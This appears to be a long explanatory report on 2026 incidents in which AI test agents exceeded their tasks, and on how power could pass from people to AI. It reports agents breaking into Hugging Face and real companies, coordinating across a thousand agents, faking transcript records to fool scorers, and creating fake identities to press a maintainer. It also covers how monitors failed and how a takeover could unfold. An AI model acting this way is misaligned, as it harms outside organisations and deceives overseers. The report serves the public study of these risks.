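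## What have agents done so far that nobody asked them to do?

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Anthropic and AISI soon disclosed smaller incidents from their own tests, in which agents broke into real companies' systems or tried to deceive real people. All of these agents had been told to break into something as part of a security exercise, but they went far beyond the targets the testers intended.

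### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 puzzles, according to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. Each puzzle gives an agent a program and names a security flaw in it, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions warned that any other method would fail. But the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the named flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

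*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI agents that were meant to work alone began exchanging messages. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which all downloaded software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. Late on 8 July, one agent posted a request for help with an impossible puzzle. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

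Agents had used the store this way before. The Algorithmic Bridge describes an agent that left a note in the store in May, asking whether anyone had a file it needed and its researchers had forgotten to upload. In early July, heavy traffic from agents caused the store to fail. OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, which erased the old messages, and restarted its tests the next day. Within about 20 hours of the first new runs, agents were exchanging messages again.

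The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any puzzle, and submitting it would have earned them full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer didn't do this, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that safeguard worked.

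On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details left exposed online. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own programs on the company's servers, and they later reached private databases and code. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during this period, more than 90% took part. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

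To study motives, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and they consider the two leading motives often hard to separate.

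Some agents also falsified records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, the agent had substituted a false command or result for the real one. Every example the investigators found was a small test, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer. But people rely on the same transcripts to find out what happened, so the technique could have misled them too.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using the stolen access but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it didn't send the email. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

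### What a six-day inquiry could establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. After the second visit, OpenAI calculated that the 285 or so transcripts they had seen covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they saw nearly all of it, judging by a random sample of 100 messages, 99 of which they could trace to a probable author. They discovered only then that agents had successfully falsified records, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. Their failure to find more elaborate deception is therefore only modest evidence that there was none.

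The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. Wijk and colleagues caught errors in its work and can't rule out that it misled them. The rest of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which Wijk and colleagues were unable to question. Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment, but estimate that they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report. They state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

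Their agreement with OpenAI covered events up to 13 July. It excluded a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. There is some evidence of a wider pattern. 80,000 Hours reports that in May 2026 METR had already listed 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, including an OpenAI model that tried to hack METR's systems.

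The attack isn't evidence of replication. OpenAI started all the agents involved, and the investigators don't describe any that copied its weights to another machine. But the agent that opened the message board passed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same puzzle and a larger budget and went on to direct much of the work. The first agent's knowledge therefore outlasted its run, as it would if replicating agents passed notes to their copies.

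The agents clearly gathered power, in the sense that they gained access nobody had granted them. They used most of it to get a better score, which fits the explanation that power-seeking can be a by-product of training agents to finish tasks. But some agents ran experiments that were almost certain to ruin their own chances and could only help the others. Being trained to finish their own tasks doesn't explain that. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which might explain it, but the investigators didn't examine this possibility.

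The evidence is strongest for agents outpacing human oversight. The agents wrote 70,000 messages in five days, and a person reading one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about eight days to read them all. OpenAI could still have ended the runs at any time, so the agents outpaced people's ability to follow events but not their ability to stop them. To use that ability, however, someone has to know that there is something to stop.

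### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first results on 30 July, and the company added a fourth incident, from January, on 9 September. In all four, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's commercial products.

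| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
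| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 went furthest. To publish its package, it needed an account with a public software registry, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. This is a small, real example of an agent seeking money without being told to, purely as a means to another goal. Mythos 5 eventually found a free email service and published the package. One system that installed the package leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

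In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think that everything they encountered was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. It had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with changes and found that the model's statements about being in a simulation poorly predicted what it would do.

When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model had judged only about 1% that way during the run. In a separate set of replays, the researchers added strong signs that the target was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of them with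 or without the added signs.

Clear statements worked better. When a line of output explicitly stated that the server was on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned that way of publishing the package, though in 22% of replays it went looking for a simulated server. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so a single warning at the start might have had little effect by the end.

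Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often in replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had looked like the encouraging case in July because it stopped on its own, but it carried on in most replays, so Anthropic now thinks it may have stopped by chance.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, which makes it difficult to predict how they would behave in a real environment.

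None of the four incidents involved replication, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. The models took login details and data, but only to complete the exercise. Oversight was mostly late. The January incident came to light in August, and the first two affected organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the event. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

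### Fake identities in a British test

AISI deliberately left the agents' internet access on and switched off the developers' filters because, according to its *Incident Report*, it wanted to measure what the models could do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. In 122 runs on two simulated networks, it asked agents using seven models to find a protected piece of data. It didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

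Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

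Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%). These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one connected line of activity.

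The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it appear to have no permitted solution. That can't fully explain the agent's behavior, because it also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

AISI later ran its own replays. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less prominent problems. Newer models again behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that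 they were being tested.

No agent copied itself in the British incident, but the handover of accounts let later agents build on what an earlier one had gathered, as the notes on OpenAI's message board had done. The agent also sought influence over a person's decision, a kind of power that barely featured in the other incidents. Oversight failed for three days, until general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour. It says that in several cases only the vigilance of individual people had prevented the agent from succeeding.

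### Breaking in, breaking out and what would come after

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguishes four kinds of event. An agent can break into someone else's system, or break out of the environment its operators meant to keep it in. In a full escape, it would keep running on computers its developer doesn't control. In an infiltration from inside, agents would secretly establish themselves within the organisation that runs them.

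AI agents have already escaped an isolated environment and broken into outside systems. OpenAI's agents did both, using a previously unknown flaw to get out before they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models didn't need to escape before breaking in, because their route to the internet was already open. AISI's agents stayed inside their sandbox, a sealed-off part of its systems, and most of their attempts to act outside it failed.

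There is no public evidence that any agent has fully escaped. All these agents depended on models that a company was running for them, and they stopped when their runs ended. In the sudden stop on 12 July, for example, the attack lost its most important coordinators at once, and no copies elsewhere took over.

Infiltration from inside is also still hypothetical, but OpenAI's agents came closer to it. They obtained administrator access to the company's internal software store, and agents later entered other parts of its infrastructure. As far as is publicly known, they were trying to cheat on tests, and nobody has reported a hidden group of agents that stayed afterwards. An agent trying to stay would need much the same access.

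*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) places three of the incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk. It came out on 6 August, before the investigators published their account of the message board, so the rating may not reflect how many agents had cooperated.

### Did the agents go "rogue"?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, speaking for herself, regards the Hugging Face attack as a major warning. She points out that six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited its tests or opened an answer file. In this attack, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to undermine their scoring. She feels that this is more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover, and expects agents to be capable of a lasting covert deployment inside an AI company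 within about six months, around the end of February 2027. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, also calls the attack the clearest warning so far.

"Halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance, but the comparison behind it is sound. The number of agents, their division of labour and their willingness to sacrifice their own results were all new, and the investigators hadn't expected them.

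Techdirt objects that "rogue" is a human metaphor that distracts from faulty engineering, and these incidents did involve a lot of faulty engineering. OpenAI set impossible puzzles and let supposedly isolated agents share a store, Anthropic believed that a connection was closed when it was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that AISI itself had accidentally attacked other organisations, which puts the responsibility on the people who ran the test.

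Some of the language about the incident is easy to mock, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's phrase "three consecutive secret AI civilizations", which Cybernetic Forests quotes. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* explains agents more plainly, as loops of prompts. This is a useful correction to talk of societies and sacrifice, but it doesn't make the break-in less serious, and a company that can't predict what its loops of prompts will do still has a control problem.

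The two readings overlap more than the argument over the word suggests. Poor engineering explains how the agents got the opportunity, but not why over 90% of those on the board took it, many after writing that doing so was outside their task. AISI (2026) treats these as separate problems, saying that a test environment should prevent harm however the models behave, and that the models' behaviour still needs explaining.

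Better-run tests could show which reading deserves more weight. If bad set-ups were the main cause, agents with solvable tasks and clear limits should hardly ever overstep. AISI's runs are some evidence against that explanation, while Anthropic's reminders partly support it. Researchers would have to count attempts as well as successes, because an agent in a properly sealed environment can't break into a company however often it tries.

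Cotra's reading would gain support if agents overstepped more often, or more ambitiously, as they became more capable. AISI found in July that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on a security test, but that more capable models didn't do so more often. It concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The finding is evidence against a simple upward trend in cheating, but a test of single agents can't detect cooperation among hundreds of them.

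Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped before finishing, so the attack can't show whether they would have kept or hidden their access afterward. Doing either would have pointed to a long-term goal.

The most informative evidence would come from work in which a model has no reason to suspect a test, with a record of how many runs went well. Anthropic has made a start by scanning about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no other incident as serious as the four. Comparable figures for OpenAI are harder to find. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that, in the same week as AISI's report, OpenAI disclosed another case of its models hacking companies.

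## How could power pass from people to AI agents?

The agents in the July incidents broke into several organisations' systems but lost their access when their runs ended or somebody locked them out. Lasting power would require much more. Agents could take power by force or deception, earn or buy it, or receive it from people who find it convenient to delegate. People who delegate a decision usually expect to benefit, so they have less reason to resist than victims of theft, who may fight back.

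### Taking power by weight of numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems might defeat humanity even if they could do only what a skilled person can do from a computer, provided there were enough of them. He assumes that the systems would coordinate to overthrow people and considers only whether they could succeed, not how likely they are to try.

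Karnofsky estimates the number of copies from the compute needed to train a system and to run it. He adapts figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, later one of the Hugging Face investigators, for a system that arrives around 2036:

1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
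4. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is enough for 317 million copies to work for a year each.

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and he thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

The number of copies that could work at once also depends on how long training took. Hardware that took a year to train the system could run 317 million copies, while hardware that took three months could run about 1.27 billion.

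The assumed date of 2036 now looks late. Agents have already proved a famous result about fluid flow, although no agent can yet do everything a remote worker can. An earlier date could also weaken the argument, because an earlier system will probably have used less compute in training. If training took 10²⁷ operations and each copy needed the same compute to run as before, the number of copies that could run for a year would fall to 317,000.

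Karnofsky's assumption that running a model takes 10¹⁴ operations per second still looks reasonable. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that used 5 trillion parameters and wrote ten tokens a second would need that much computation. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run each copy, but long written reasoning increases the computation needed for each task.

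The copies would also need hardware. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough for ten copies, so 317 million copies would need about 32 million H100s. At the rental price of $17,000 a year mentioned earlier, these would cost about $540 billion a year, or $1,700 per copy. A company would gladly pay that for a year of skilled work, but a rogue population would face the hardware limits that already make copying difficult. For comparison, OpenAI's 10,000 mathematics agents worked for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working for about 100 years.

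### From many workers to victory over states

People could respond to a revolt by switching off the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks AI systems would first need an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run safely. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or run on a company's servers while making them appear to do normal work. Or they might already operate enough military equipment to defend a territory. From their headquarters, they could make money, develop weapons and build robots.

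A large workforce of AI systems wouldn't guarantee victory, since small armies with better weapons have often conquered larger populations. The systems would also need energy, factories and weapons, which people control. Karnofsky expects people to connect AI to robots, factories and drones because doing so is profitable. This is plausible, but it means the takeover he describes would be easiest after people had already handed over much of that control.

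Copies of one system also share its weaknesses. Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that companies using copies of the same agent may all make the same mistakes at once. A trick that fooled one copy might fool millions, whereas 317 million people would have different knowledge and habits. But identical copies might also find it easier to cooperate.

Karnofsky doesn't think rival companies' and governments' AI systems would keep one another in check, because he assumes they would cooperate against people. Bales suggests that if no single system were dominant, people could ally with some systems against others. The Hugging Face attack makes it more plausible that one company's agents would cooperate, but those agents faced no rivals. Karnofsky expects warning signs, but points out that revolutions can move from scattered trouble to open fighting very quickly.

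The arithmetic gives good reason to fear a hostile population of AI agents of that size once people can no longer shut it down, but much less reason to think the agents could reach that point while people still controlled their electricity.

### What an agent can own or sign for

A company can own a building and sue its tenants because the law treats it as a person. Hadfield and Koh point out that people's legal identity had to develop too. In ancient Athens, only citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. AI agents are not legal persons, and no comparable system of identity and registration yet exists for them.

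A government could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for what the agent does. Or it could make agents legal persons that own assets in their own names. Courts could then seize those assets when an agent caused harm, but agents would also gain a lawful way to accumulate wealth.

An agent can control money without legally owning it. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) describes a future system, as capable as human experts at most tasks, that opens cryptocurrency wallets, sends payments and rents servers. Anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend the money in it, so the agent wouldn't need a bank's approval. But it couldn't sue a supplier who took its money and delivered nothing, and it would still need somebody to sign for land or a factory.

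### Working through a person or a company

A person could set up a company and approve whatever an AI agent proposes. The company could then own property, hire staff and go to court. The person would legally be in charge and could dismiss the agent at any time, but might be afraid to overrule it if they didn't understand the business it ran. Karnofsky notes that property held this way would officially belong to people, so the authorities might not notice anything wrong.

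Making the owner liable would encourage closer supervision, but Hadfield and Koh explain why this is difficult. The law rarely holds people responsible for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and an employer is usually liable only for what an agent does within its authority. An instruction such as "make $1 million" leaves the limits of that authority unclear.

A company with few assets makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of earning $1 million and a 10% chance of causing $20 million of damage. Society loses $1.1 million on average. But if the owner can lose only the $100,000 invested in the company, the owner gains $890,000 on average and so has a financial incentive to go ahead. Making the agent a legal person would not help if it also had only $100,000.

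Agents can also gain economic influence that nobody intended. Hadfield and Koh cite studies in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in laboratories and in real markets. The extra profit went to the companies that used the algorithms. An agent therefore gains power from earning money only if its owner lets it decide how to spend the money.

### Agents with their users' accounts

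A personal agent without its own bank account can spend money through its user's. According to a December 2026 report in Fortune, OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, in about six weeks, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

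A single agent has little power of its own because its user can disconnect the account, but the combined effect of many agents could be large. If 10 million people each let an agent choose $100 of purchases a month, agents would direct $12 billion of spending a year.

Hadfield and Koh explain that agents' mistakes would largely cancel out in a big market if they were independent and favoured no particular seller. But if many agents ran on one model that favoured a particular marketplace, the mistakes would add up, and prices would no longer reflect what people want. That marketplace would gain power even though every user had agreed to the arrangement.

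### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that many such decisions could gradually disempower humanity without any revolt. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting, but also without trying, because institutions need their work and money. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers pay for it, and customers can pay because they earn wages elsewhere. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. If machines did the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what companies produce.

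Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Some governments that get most of their revenue from oil are less responsive to their citizens, and relying on taxes from AI companies might have a similar effect. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey it.

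Culture is the least obvious case. A harmful ideology has always needed people to spread it, so one that destroyed its followers would eventually die out. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could keep spreading such ideas even as the people who held them suffered.

Competition pushes countries as well as companies to replace people with AI, since a country that relies on human officials or soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Power could pass to AI agents in this way even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, so teaching agents to obey would not solve the problem.

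People could grow richer while power passed to AI agents. Suppose people direct 70% of the spending in an economy of 100 units. If the economy grows to 1,000 units and they direct 140 of them, they have twice as much to spend, but their share has fallen to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford even necessities.

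### Would ownership, votes and law protect people?

One objection is that people would still own the machines, so shareholders could live on profits instead of wages and replace an agent that served them badly. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners might be unable to supervise so many decisions made so quickly. They also reply that people without shares would have to rely on government payments, which would give the government power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. The second reply is stronger, because an owner who can sell or switch off a machine still has real power, even without understanding all its decisions.

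Citizens would also keep the vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice and drafting laws until elections have little effect on what governments do. The comparison with oil states only partly supports their argument. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' work.

Courts and regulators could set limits too, but laws written with AI might become so complicated that people could not follow them without AI. Companies could also use their wealth to change the rules, as the tobacco industry did for decades by influencing governments and public opinion.

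In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that real societies argue, organise and sometimes reverse course, whereas in gradual scenarios each change makes the next one worse and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička borrows the historian Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

He is probably right that the decline would not be smooth. But resistance is most effective while institutions still need the people who resist. A strike by drivers can stop a city today, but would have little effect once most vehicles drove themselves. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. People could use those figures to notice that they were losing influence while they could still do something about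 it.

### The quarrel of November 2026

In November, AI companies publicly disputed what people should hand over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

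Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that he opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would consider limits on AI that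 builds its own successors with too little supervision, and would slow some uses to give people time to adapt to job losses.

Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him about the slogans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

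Amodei's and Altman's public positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", and Altman had already called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Their companies both sell agents that do more and more without supervision, and have commercial reasons to reassure the public.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it may be hard to maintain. An official might ask one agent to draft a rule, another to summarise the public's comments and a third to decide whom to inspect. Each agent would only be completing a task, yet together they would be doing much of the work of government. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of accumulation, which a promise never to let AI govern doesn't prevent.

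Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry have already accepted a handover of power to AI. He calls this the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they consider it inevitable, not because they think it is good. An essay version, *The Silent Consensus*, states that the views are his own. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who saw rule by a benevolent AI as "not my preferred outcome" but could see no other option. Expecting a handover can help bring it about, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can contribute to its failure by withdrawing their money. Engineers who think a handover is inevitable have little reason to design products that would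 prevent it.

### When does an agent's gain become humanity's loss?

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over people. A researcher who becomes rich by curing a disease gains the first kind, and the patients can do more too. Instrumental convergence gives agents a reason to seek the power to do things, so an argument that they will disempower humanity must also show why they would take power from people.

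Bales describes three ways in which people could lose power. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over them, incapacitation means that they can no longer build good lives, and disenfranchisement means that they lose their influence over the course of civilisation. Applied to the cases in this section, the distinctions give different answers:

| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
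|---|---|---|---|
| An agent earns money by selling useful software | No | No | No |
| An agent blackmails a company director | Yes, of one person | Possibly, of that person | No |
| People live well in an economy that machines direct | Not necessarily | No | Largely |
| Karnofsky's AI population wins | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bales thinks the worst outcomes from agents that deliberately seek power depend heavily on how far the agents' goals extend. An agent that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, might treat even minor human interference as a threat.

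Even an ambitious agent might prefer trade to force, because war brings losses and people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. Bales adds that an agent has a reason to dominate people only while it needs their labour or fears their resistance, and a sufficiently advanced one might do neither. But such an agent could still incapacitate people by taking the land and energy they need.

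Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AI systems are far more capable than people and have unlimited ambitions, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative. He acknowledges that a large number of agents with modest goals, each taking a little, could also leave people without enough, but he leaves that possibility for others to examine.

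## Can human oversight keep pace with AI agents?

People can reverse a loss of power to AI agents only while they can see what the agents are doing and can still stop them. Oversight can fall behind in four ways. Agents may act before anyone can react, or do more than anyone has time to check. Reviewers may not understand the work they read. Or people may know what is wrong but no longer have a practical way to intervene. Hiring more reviewers helps with the volume of work but not with a failure that is over in a minute. An off-switch helps little if reviewers don't understand the work well enough to know whether to use it.

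### Fourteen seconds in 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2010) traced much of the crash to a large fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its selling pace to recent trading volume and ignored the price.

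High-speed trading firms' programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

Nobody could have worked this out in 14 seconds, let alone stopped it. An automatic rule in the exchange's computers stopped it by suspending trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

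People oversaw the market by writing the rule beforehand and cancelling trades afterwards. The same approach can work for AI agents if someone can specify the danger sign in advance and undo the damage later. The second condition isn't met if an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, because the hospital can't take them back.

### Ten thousand changes a day

Agents can also outpace people through their numbers, even if each agent works slowly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each makes 10 changes a day to the company's software. If each reviewer can read 20 changes a day, the company would need 500 reviewers to read all 10,000. With 100 reviewers, it could read only 2,000, leaving 80% unread.

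Reading a random fifth of an agent's changes is still useful if the agent misbehaves repeatedly. If an agent makes one harmful change every day, the chance that reviewers miss all of them for ten days is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful changes they read, the chance rises to about 35%. But an agent that makes a single harmful change has at least an 80% chance of getting it past reviewers, and one change may be enough to leak a password.

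Some companies already have very large volumes of code to check. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

That doesn't mean the engineers did 45 times as much useful work. METR (2026) suggested in July that AI might write wordier code than people do, and that much of the extra code might not have been worth writing before AI. Both are good reasons to doubt productivity claims, but reviewers still have to read the extra code.

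Anthropic also estimated, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which also means the company already relies on AI to keep track of what AI does. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the safety advocate Nathan Calvin lists the 26% among criticisms of the company, while Amodei regards it as ordinary business.

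### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, but the share later reverted, or undone, did not rise. The revert rate therefore doesn't support the simplest worry about AI-written code, that people will stop checking it and the software will get worse.

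Review changed a great deal, however. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests, and their total number grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers acting as reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Applying those percentages to the total gives a rough picture of the change:

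| Pull requests, with the early-2025 total set at 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The company kept up by letting changes skip human review rather than by getting reviewers to read faster. AI-written changes also took more of reviewers' attention. They were larger than other changes, and even after He and colleagues adjusted for size, people left about 9% more comments on them and took about 20% longer to accept them after the first review.

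The steady revert rate is evidence against this concern, since a large increase in broken code should have raised the rate. But code is reverted only after somebody notices a problem. The rate would miss a subtle security flaw that nobody had found, and it may be less sensitive when fewer people read the code. It measures ordinary mistakes better than actions an agent conceals.

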